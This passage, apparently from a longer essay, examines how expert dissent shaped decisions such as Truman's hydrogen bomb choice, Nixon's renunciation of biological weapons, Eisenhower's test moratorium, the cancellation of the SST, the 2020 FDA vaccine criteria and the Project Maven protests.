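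The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, did claim that L was large. On November 23 they advised Defense Secretary Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also argued that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. They met on December 22 but not again for more than a month, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. On January 13, the Joint Chiefs sent Johnson a longer paper rebutting the scientists. Truman soon learned of its contents and thought that it "made a lot of sense." He had accepted much of the military's answer before the three advisers, who were supposed to weigh both sides, made a recommendation.

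The faction urging caution was also shrinking. Smyth suggested to a congressional committee on January 27 that he might now support the bomb, and Pike told the committee that he did not know what his views were. Rabi later regretted that the advisers had gone home after their October meeting while the bomb's supporters kept lobbying. Oppenheimer had tried and failed to persuade Acheson, an old friend. Acheson asked an associate how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example."

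The three officials met for the second time on January 31, 1950. They unanimously recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, although Lilienthal was reluctant. Acheson had wanted to state explicitly that the president was deferring any decision on production, but dropped this when Johnson objected. They took the recommendation to Truman the same day, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting.

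The meeting was short because Truman had almost made up his mind. He respected Acheson's judgment, and members of Congress were pressing him to approve the bomb. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the commission would "continue" its work. This wording made the decision look like existing policy, which anyone who wanted to stop the work would then have to overturn.

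The decision to test the bomb soon led to preparations to produce it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategic review that Truman ordered the same day, quotes the paper behind his order, which had raised the question of whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge more fundamental decisions. On March 10, less than six weeks later, Truman secretly approved the preparations before anyone had shown that the bomb would work, partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. Fuchs's exposure probably does not explain the January decision. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later wrote that Truman's three advisers already knew of it on January 31, but Galison and Bernstein found no evidence for this from the time and considerable evidence against it.

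### The case for going ahead

The supporters had a serious argument about L, which Strauss made most fully in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). If the Soviets had started years earlier, they might already be close to a bomb, and they could become its only owner if the United States renounced it. Strauss did not think the Kremlin would believe a renunciation. If the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take that as a sign of an imminent attack. The option to reverse course, which Smyth considered an advantage of waiting, could therefore be dangerous to use.

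The supporters also doubted that D was as large as the scientists believed. Senator Brien McMahon asked Truman what moral difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The commission had warned that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that later studies had raised that number to many hundreds.

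It was reasonable to fear the worst, because in the late 1940s the United States had very little information about Soviet progress even on an ordinary atomic bomb (Holloway 1996). Lawrence and Alvarez reasoned that the Soviets had a strong incentive to concentrate on the Super, because they would struggle to match American production of atomic bombs. A Soviet monopoly on the Super might let Stalin threaten Western Europe or demand surrender. If q is 0.9, holding back is worthwhile only when D is more than nine times L, and few presidents would take that risk if L might include losing a war.

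But the military had done little work to show that L was so large. Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the advisory committee in October that the Super's chief value was "psychological." In November a Pentagon official, Robert LeBaron, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they might use it or what it would add to existing bombs. He expected ideas to follow once the weapon existed.

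Truman also did not try the best way to learn more about q, which was to ask the Soviets, although several of his advisers had proposed versions of this. Fermi and Rabi wanted a pledge, Smyth wanted new negotiations, and even Dean and Strauss would have tried secret diplomacy first. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported building the bomb, but about half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets before deciding. A Soviet refusal would mostly have confirmed what Truman already believed, and Stalin could have accepted and then cheated. But the commission expected development to take at least three years, so a few weeks of talks while theoretical work continued would have caused little delay.

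### What the tests showed

The tests that followed give some evidence about who was right:

| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first superbomb device | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that was only partly thermonuclear | A few hundred kilotons |
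| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, a superbomb readily adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb | A few megatons |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the gap between matching American and Soviet hydrogen bomb designs at three years. Many people have thought it was only about nine months because they count the Soviet test of 1953 as a hydrogen bomb, but that device got only a limited boost from fusion and could not be scaled up as the American Mike device could.

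York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) uses this chronology to examine what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead. In what he considered the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a superbomb in November 1955, but the Americans would have detected the partly thermonuclear test of August 1953 and started a crash program. The real program took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York allowed for better computers and further research on boosted bombs, and estimated that the United States would have had a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

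A difference of a few months would have mattered little, because it usually takes several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons. In the meantime the United States would have had its fission stockpile, including bombs like King. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken years longer without Mike, because they learned from the test that a much better design existed and may have found clues to it in the fallout. The best outcome would have been a delay long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree not to build superbombs at all. York gave this much less than even odds but thought it was worth a small risk.

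Evidence from the Soviet side suggests that York was too optimistic about the delay, because the Soviets had begun before Truman made his decision. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took Fuchs's information as proof of an intensive American effort and in 1948 added a second team of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov. The American effort barely existed at the time. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) dates the high-priority Soviet program to the months after the August 1949 atomic test, also before Truman's announcement.

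Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, from building the bomb, and that they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet project in 1952, says the Americans had a four-year head start and the Soviets caught up by 1955, which does not suggest that the Soviet program needed years of extra time. The importance of Mike's fallout is also doubtful, because Soviet designers later denied learning anything useful from it. Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concludes that espionage helped early Soviet work but that many of the important ideas were independent.

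The supporters were therefore probably right that q was close to 1, at least until Stalin died in March 1953. But the Soviet evidence weakens York's claim about L much less, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviets lost no time. If he is right about that case, holding back would have left the United States without the most powerful bomb for a few months, while it still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets. A small chance of avoiding the superbomb could have justified accepting that disadvantage.

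York's estimate of L leaves out politics. Americans might have panicked at a Soviet superbomb, as they did over the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and allies might have lost confidence. His timetable also assumes that American scientists would have found the key idea about as quickly after 1953 as they did after 1950. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in early 1951, while preparing a test that the crash program had prompted. On balance, the committee had the better argument about military risk, but nobody could have been sure of that in January 1950, and Truman had to consider more than military risk.

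The committee's dissent did not change the decision on the main question, even though it was timely, nearly unanimous and addressed to the right people. Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb also counted against him when he lost his security clearance in 1954.

### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision came out of a review that his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested that spring. A panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended ending the offensive program, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government's arms control agency and knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the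 ability to make such weapons.

The dissenters could again argue that L was small, and much more easily this time. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that uses them. Large American trials in the 1960s suggested that germs could still kill people over huge areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons that could do this more predictably. Nixon expected to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so he did not need germs to deter one.

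Meselson also made an unusual argument about D. Biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. Even if the Soviets kept their program, American restraint might discourage other countries from starting one. This appeal to self-interest was more likely to persuade Nixon than an appeal to world opinion.

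It is hard to say how much credit the advisers deserve. The government was under pressure over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and members of Congress were asking questions after thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas. These events help explain why Nixon wanted to act, but they explain less well why he gave up the whole offensive biological program and kept a stock of chemical weapons. His scientific advisers had drawn a similar distinction, so it is plausible that they changed his decision, although he might have reached the same one through Laird alone.

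The Soviet Union did go ahead with biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling them, and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found their explanation plausible, but he later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. Western governments did not learn the full size of the program until scientists who had worked in it defected, beginning in 1989.

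The 1969 decision did not depend on predicting that the Soviets would follow, a prediction that would have been badly wrong. A larger American stock of anthrax would not have made anybody immune to the Soviet one, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. L was not quite zero, since the Soviet program worked on smallpox and drug-resistant plague, and American experts lost some of their knowledge of how such weapons behave. Renunciation may also have encouraged the Soviets by leaving them without a competitor. Even so, the United States probably lost little by holding back alone.

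Fermi and Rabi had proposed relying on detection, which would have worked much better for hydrogen bombs than for biological weapons. A hydrogen bomb test produces fallout that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, while a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. A country that cannot check what its rival is doing should be more willing to hold back when it would lose little by being deceived, as in 1969.

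### Races that were partly imagined

A decision-maker can also race against a rival who has already slowed down or never really started. Scientists on the Manhattan Project reasonably feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, because German chemists had discovered fission. But in June 1942 the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, learned from the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that a bomb would take years. Germany kept a small research program and never built the enormous plants a bomb required.

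According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get the bomb. They apparently did not try hard to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. An American intelligence mission found convincing proof only in November 1944, among German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

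Intelligence officers could not easily prove that Germany had no bomb project, but they could look for hard-to-hide signs of one. If they had started with even odds that Germany was building a bomb, and had a 90 percent chance of finding the plants if it was, finding nothing would have cut the probability to about 9 percent (0.05/0.55). That result would have justified asking what the American bomb was for while there was still time to discuss it, though perhaps not stopping work in 1943, since a mistake could have lost the war. By the summer of 1945, when the Chicago scientists raised the question, the project no longer depended on a German threat to keep going.

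The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviets tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that they would have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. If this "missile gap" opened, a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

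The prediction was based on how many missiles the Soviets could build, and a few insiders objected that they were actually building fewer. In a national estimate of June 1961, the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy said the Soviets had only a few missiles ready, while the Air Force said they had more than 100. All three services had an interest in the answer, because a large gap favored spending on Air Force missiles over Army and Navy programs. Satellite photographs settled the dispute. By September the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the Soviets probably had only about four missiles, compared with around 40 for the United States.

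*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams tend to be less careful when they know more about their rivals. But the photographs showed that the Soviets had scarcely entered the race, and a team that learns it has no serious competitor loses its reason to cut corners. A dissenter who hears that a rival is close behind can therefore reasonably ask whether anyone has seen the rival's factory or only inferred that the rival could build one.

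Learning that a rival is behind does not always stop a buildup already under way. The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the missile gap favored the United States. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted many more. The Soviets, who were in fact behind, began a large buildup of their own.

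## Second opinions and allies outside the organization

Truman received one written statement of the scientists' case against the hydrogen bomb, while the bomb's supporters kept lobbying him until he decided. A dissenter facing a similar imbalance can try to get a second group of experts regular access to the decision-maker, or take the case to an outside institution that can refuse money or approval even if the decision-maker disagrees. In the insulin pump case, the tester might ask the company's outside medical advisers to brief the chief executive, or tell the regulator about the double doses.

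### Eisenhower's new advisers

For most of the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from people who wanted it to continue. They included Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, reports that all three men opposed a test ban when Eisenhower raised it, and that Teller called a halt "a crime against humanity." The government had another group of scientists, the Science Advisory Committee, but Truman never asked for its advice after creating it in 1951, and its members nearly resigned together.

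The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave these scientists their chance. Eleven days later they met Eisenhower. Their chairman, Isidor Rabi, had been Eisenhower's friend since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Rabi asked him to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of MIT, suggested a committee to support the adviser. By December Killian had the job and the group had become the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with direct access to Eisenhower.

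Killian, Rabi and the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that American nuclear weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a test ban would preserve the lead. Strauss and Teller had treated a halt to testing as a sacrifice. If Killian's group was right, a ban would hurt the United States only if the Soviets cheated, so the case for one depended heavily on whether anyone could detect cheating.

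### What the Bethe panel concluded

Killian appointed a panel under Bethe to study that question. Eight of its ten members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, so it was not a group of critics. In March 1958 the panel told the National Security Council that a practical network could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except some small underground ones. The network would need about 70 stations inside the two countries, inspectors with immediate access to suspicious sites, and some flights overhead. It would take about two years to become fully operational.

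Earthquakes were the main difficulty. About 2,500 disturbances a year exceeded a size that is still classified. The panel thought stations inside the Soviet Union could positively identify 88 percent of them as earthquakes. That left about 300 a year that might be secret tests, and checking each one would require a visit. Above a larger size, only about 35 a year would remain in doubt.

The panel pointed out that a network might deter cheating without catching every test, because the risk of exposure would grow if the Soviets needed several tests. For example, if each secret test had a 30 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one in a series of five would be exposed was 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵).

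The panel did not recommend a halt to testing, and it opposed one before the end of Hardtack, the American test series planned for that year. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of warhead by December, but also expected the Soviets to have warheads for most of their major military needs. Its members could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily, and said they had not had time to assess this in detail.

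PSAC made that judgment itself and, with one member dissenting, recommended ending tests in principle and holding talks with the Soviets about monitoring. Separating the technical study from the recommendation probably helped, because people from the weapons laboratories had taken part in the study. Opponents could still reject PSAC's conclusion, but they could less easily dismiss the evidence as the work of campaigners.

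### How much the advisers changed

Eisenhower followed PSAC's suggestion closely. In April 1958 he proposed technical talks. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed on the outline of a monitoring network. On August 22, the day after the talks ended, he offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviets did the same. The United States stopped on schedule, and the Soviets stopped after two more tests in early November.

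Other pressures pushed him the same way. Fallout from the Bravo test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. That month, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States was facing harsh criticism at the United Nations over fallout. On March 31, just after completing a large series of tests, the Soviets announced that they would stop testing if others did too.

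Eisenhower also needed less persuading than Truman had. In 1955 he asked Strauss why the country needed more bombs, and in April 1958 he told Killian that Teller and Lawrence had never completely convinced him. Strauss left the Atomic Energy Commission that summer.

The moratorium looks like a change of course for which PSAC deserves part of the credit, although PSAC did not convert a president who wanted to keep testing. Neither the protests nor the Soviet announcement addressed the objection that the Soviets would cheat, but PSAC gave Eisenhower an answer from people he trusted. Fallout also does not explain why he suspended underground tests, which produce very little of it.

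By early 1959 new American data showed that small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts in Geneva had assumed. The Bethe panel had warned that this might happen. Negotiations for a full treaty dragged on, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended Eisenhower's hopes of an agreement.

The Soviets announced at the end of August 1961 that they would resume testing, and began the next day or soon after. They had clearly prepared in secret, and their tests that autumn included the largest bomb anyone has ever exploded. Intelligence analysts had foreseen part of this. The Bethe panel had cited their estimate that the Soviets would probably denounce a moratorium openly instead of cheating if they badly needed to test and stood a reasonable chance of being caught. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after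 the Soviets.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests, which had posed the most problems for monitoring. The earlier moratorium had stopped American and Soviet testing for almost three years, and the treaty prevented most of the fallout, but both countries continued to develop new warheads through underground tests.

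### The supersonic airliner

George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian as science adviser, recalls in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that PSAC's early fights with the military were "completely in camera." This secrecy suited the advisers when the president was listening to them. Under Richard Nixon, some of them took a dispute to Congress instead.

The dispute concerned the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. President John F. Kennedy committed the government to it in June 1963, seven months after Britain and France announced their own, Concorde, and one day after Pan American announced an order for six Concordes. Kennedy took his market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the program.

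*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in a 1974 book on science advisers by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, gives a detailed history of the project. Kennedy named three problems that could justify stopping or redirecting it: technical failure, poor economics, and too much public disturbance from sonic booms, the explosive noise of a supersonic aircraft's shock wave. He also required that the airplane weigh 350,000 pounds and that its boom at cruising speed stay below 1.5 pounds per square foot. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds and the expected boom had risen to 2. These limits could have worked as thresholds set in advance, but missing them did not oblige anyone to stop. The FAA, which ran the program and wanted it to succeed, accepted a heavier and louder airplane.

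In 1964 the FAA had tested how people might react by subjecting Oklahoma City to sonic booms averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, eight times a day for five months. Afterwards, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and nearly 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

Concorde helped the program survive such results. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, calls Concorde a shield against critics, even though most of the senior officials who reviewed the evidence doubted that it was much of a threat. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who led a cabinet-level review, said in 1965 that Concorde should not determine the pace of American work. The CIA predicted delays for Concorde, while the FAA collected more favorable reports from manufacturers and airlines.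 Airline reservations for Concorde were among the FAA's best evidence, but Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, told McNamara's committee that his airline's orders were "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American airplane was late. According to Horwitch, fear of Concorde was never strong enough to speed up the SST, but at times it was crucial to the program's survival.

Nixon ordered two reviews of the planned American supersonic airliner when he took office in 1969. One, by senior officials, found that the economics were doubtful, that the noise would be intolerable to many people and that the rival Concorde also had poor prospects. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* quotes a letter from Hendrik Houthakker, an economist who took part in the review. He accused the Transportation Department of distorting the panel's views in its draft summary and said that "white elephants"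 would not improve American prestige.

Outside experts led by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, conducted the other review and recommended ending government support. Nixon announced in September that he would go ahead, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

### Garwin's testimony

The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' review released that autumn, but Congress still funded the SST by about the same lopsided margins as in earlier years.

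Garwin's report remained secret. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had advised against the SST in March 1969. But in April 1970 he wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was "highly critical," according to *Advising or Legitimizing?*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book. He told another congressman that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

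But DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who can work for one as long as he does not use information from another. By this rule, he could tell Congress what he thought of the airplane without revealing what he had told the president. In *Remembering Richard Garwin*, Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025) note that he was careful to speak only for himself.

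In his best-known comparison, Garwin testified that one SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. The SST's noise level was 125 decibels, and the limit for jumbo jets was 108. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so a 17-decibel difference means about 50 times the power (10^1.7). The Transportation Department disputed the claim, but technical witnesses agreed with him.

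Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, also broke ranks, testifying in May 1970 that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might add a lot of water vapor to the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer. By 1974 scientists thought that water vapor was perhaps less of a problem than he had suggested, and that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust might be a much greater one.

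In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the SST. In March 1971 both houses voted to end the program, the Senate by 51 to 46.

### Who stopped the SST

Garwin's clearest effect was on the vote of Senator Thomas McIntyre, who opposed the SST. An official of the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom said a ninety-minute conversation with Garwin was the biggest influence on McIntyre. The final Senate result would have been different if three opponents had changed sides, so a few such conversations could have been decisive. But the official was an ally of Garwin's, and there is no comparable evidence for other senators.

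The public campaign began three years before Garwin testified. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League in 1967 with John Edsall, a biologist. Shurcliff ran it in his spare time, using only public information, and it grew to about 4,000 members. He mailed thousands of copies of a handbook to members of Congress and others, and newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" that flights would create. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the campaign's victory.

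By the time of the votes, though, the administration had promised not to fly the SST at supersonic speed over the United States. The promise did not reduce noise at airports, which was the subject of Garwin's comparison. The sonic boom still mattered because the promise cut the number of routes, and so the number of airplanes Boeing could hope to sell. Much of what the campaigners achieved may therefore have appeared in the debate as an argument about money.

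Cost alone was a strong argument. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars, the economy was weak, and fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the SST contracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew one showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities, and that expert testimony settled the matter.

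The timing suggests that Garwin's influence was modest. Congress could read the officials' unfavorable review by the end of 1969, but its votes hardly changed. Over the next year the environmental movement grew, a coalition of groups began lobbying together, and the SST became an issue in the 1970 elections. Garwin testified during the same year, so his effect is hard to separate from the effects of these developments. He probably made the opposition more credible and may have won some votes, but Congress would have had strong reasons to cancel the project without him.

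Concorde entered service in 1976, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. The SST's supporters had correctly predicted that this rival would go ahead, but the United States lost very little by letting it do so.

### The vaccine criteria of 2020

The Covid-19 vaccine race put similar pressure on the FDA, the American drug regulator. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020 before finishing large trials. President Donald Trump repeatedly suggested that an American vaccine could be ready before the election on November 3, and Pfizer had said in July that it might seek authorization as early as October.

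Career officials in the agency's vaccine center wanted a company to follow at least half of its trial participants for two months after their final dose before asking for emergency authorization. The follow-up would give side effects time to appear and show whether protection lasted beyond the first few weeks. The requirement would also make authorization before the election almost impossible, because Pfizer had begun its main trial only in late July and gave its two doses three weeks apart.

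The agency sent its guidance to the White House for review in September, and the *Washington Post* reported the two-month standard on September 22. Trump said the next day that the White House might not approve it and that it sounded like a political move. His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, questioned the requirement, and the guidance stalled.

The officials then put the criteria in briefing papers for the October 22 meeting of the agency's outside advisory committee on vaccines. The agency publishes its papers for such meetings, and it posted these online on October 6. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called it a "political hit job."

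By then the manufacturers had made it harder for the White House to rush authorization. On September 8 the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, pledged to seek authorization only after their vaccine had proved safe and effective in a large trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. A biotechnology trade group later urged the government to publish the new criteria.

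One company's restraint would not have stopped the others, but a joint pledge gave each company some assurance that a rival would not get ahead by cutting corners while it waited. The commitment was weak, with no penalty and no mention of two months. The companies also had a commercial reason to make it, since a vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

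The officials' requirement changed Pfizer's timetable. On October 16 the company said it would not apply for authorization before the third week of November, because it needed the two months of safety data. It announced strong results on November 9 and applied on November 20, and the agency authorized the vaccine on December 11. Publishing the criteria may have mattered less than this suggests, because the agency had already told companies privately what it expected. But once the standard was public, officials could no longer lower it unnoticed.

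Waiting for the safety data delayed the application by at most eleven days, counting from the November 9 results. The full delay may have been longer, because Pfizer, after talks with the agency, had also dropped a plan to check its results after only 32 cases of Covid-19. That check might have produced an answer earlier. With more than 3,000 Americans a day dying of the disease by January, even a short delay was harmful, although early supplies were so limited that faster authorization would have protected relatively few people.

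The two months of follow-up gave better evidence that protection lasted, and a reason to believe that the timing had not been chosen to suit the election. The extra follow-up did not uncover a serious danger, and it was never likely to reveal very rare ones, because only about 22,000 people in the trial received the vaccine. If none of them had a particular side effect, that would rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 7,000 (3/22,000). Heart inflammation, a rare side effect seen mostly in young men, became apparent in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

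### What the allies supplied

PSAC gave Eisenhower's sceptical scientists continuing access to him. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb had gone home after writing their report, but Killian worked in the White House and could answer Strauss's arguments as they came up. DuBridge also had access under Nixon, but it was of little use, and he ended up defending a decision he had advised against. Access helps most when the decision-maker is undecided or already has doubts.

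Congress could refuse to pay for the SST, so Garwin and Shurcliff did not have to change Nixon's mind. The vaccine officials had formal authority but were vulnerable to pressure from the White House. Making their criteria public allowed doctors, manufacturers and state governments to object if anyone weakened the criteria. New York had already announced that it would review any vaccine itself.

Outsiders also need documents and the expertise to judge them. The *New York Times* accurately reported the SST officials' unfavorable views in March 1969, but widespread interest came only when Reuss obtained the documents seven months later. When someone leaked an advisory report that dismissed concerns about the herbicide 2,4,5-T, a group of independent scientists was ready to criticize it, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency rejected the report's advice. The leak would probably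 have achieved much less if it had gone to people who could not judge the chemistry.

### The case against going outside

An adviser who goes public may never be consulted again. The president can replace them with a "yes man," as Primack and von Hippel acknowledge in *The Advisor's Dilemma*, and the harm over many decisions could outweigh the good that publicity does in one. Other advisers may also lose their access. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, and Garwin (2022) suggests in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* that his report on the supersonic transport may have contributed.

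Decision-makers may also stop asking for candid advice if they expect to read it in the newspaper. A federal appeals court considered this in April 1971, in a suit by two citizens seeking the Garwin report. Writing for the court, Bazelon (1971) held in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* that the report was an agency record and that the public had a particular need for information about technology. He sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether any exemption applied, and suggested that factual material would be harder to withhold than advice. Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but warned that officials need private advice from subordinates, because people are less frank when they fear disclosure. The ruling came three weeks after Congress ended the SST, too late for the report to affect the votes.

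*The Advisor's Dilemma* replies that advisers tend to overestimate what they will achieve by staying quiet. Suppose an adviser expects to face five more decisions, each as important as the present one, and to have a 20 percent chance of changing each. Staying quiet would then seem to change one decision on average, which is better than a 30 percent chance of winning the present dispute by going public. But if the true chance is 2 percent, staying quiet would change only a tenth of a decision on average, and going public is the better choice. Primack and von Hippel give the example of scientists who secretly advised in 1966 that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. The bombing continued, and the military partly adopted their alternative, an electronic barrier, and developed it into something far larger. One leader of the study later said he had been "a dupe."

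They also write that they know of no adviser who sought publicity for an unfounded concern. This offers limited reassurance, because they were writing about advisers whose warnings they mostly found convincing, and they could easily have missed a false alarm that faded quickly. Insiders who go public can be wrong, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

Seeking allies outside the organization can reduce public trust in it, even when the dissenters are right. Pfizer announced its results six days after the 2020 election, and Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding them back to hurt him. FDA officials had insisted on two months of follow-up data partly so that people would trust the vaccine, but the public fight over the rule gave some of Trump's supporters a new reason to distrust it.

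## Collective refusal and resignation

Garwin and the vaccine officials relied on outsiders who could refuse funding or object in public. Employees without such allies can withhold their own work by turning down an assignment or resigning. A lone resignation seldom changes a decision, but a threat by most of the staff to resign can reverse one within days.

### When withdrawing work gives leverage

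Suppose 20 engineers are finishing the software for an insulin pump that launches in a week. Any 12 of them could finish on time, but no fewer, and a replacement would need three months of training. The company can still launch on time if eight engineers resign. If a ninth resigns, the head of product has to bargain with the engineers, even if the double doses seen in testing still look like a fault in the test rig.

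If each of 20 engineers independently has a 30 percent chance of quitting, the chance that at least nine quit is about 11 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 75 percent. A moderate rise in each person's willingness to quit can therefore make a group resignation much more likely, which greatly increases the group's power. People are usually more willing to quit when they know that colleagues will too.

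Engineers who refuse work or threaten to resign have leverage when their skills are scarce, they act together and the company has no time to replace them. They would lose it if the company could quickly hire contractors, or if the launch were a year away. Managers are also more likely to believe a threat to resign if the staff have other jobs to go to.

If only the tester resigns, the launch goes ahead and nobody at the next meeting brings up the double doses. Hirschman saw this as a general problem with exit, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. A tester who joins the rival may also help it launch sooner, which gives the head of product another reason to hurry. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its safety priorities and joined Anthropic, a close rival, within weeks, while OpenAI disbanded the safety team he had helped lead.

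### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British team in early 1944. He feared a German bomb and thought only the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and he asked to leave. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

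The work continued without Rotblat, since the laboratory had many physicists and did not depend on his skills. He had also promised to keep silent, so colleagues with similar doubts could not learn that someone had acted on them. Rotblat later wrote that many stayed because they were curious about the science, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

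Joseph Rotblat gave up little influence over the bomb by leaving the Manhattan Project, since the Chicago scientists who stayed and protested in 1945 did not change the plan to use it. Leaving freed him to work against nuclear weapons for decades. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

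### Project Maven

Google's staff had more success in 2018. The company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon program, to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai by April, when the press published it, and the total later passed 4,000. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war." About a dozen people resigned.

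On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The decision not to renew matched what staff had asked for, and Greene linked it to their protest, so this is good evidence that the protest changed Google's course.

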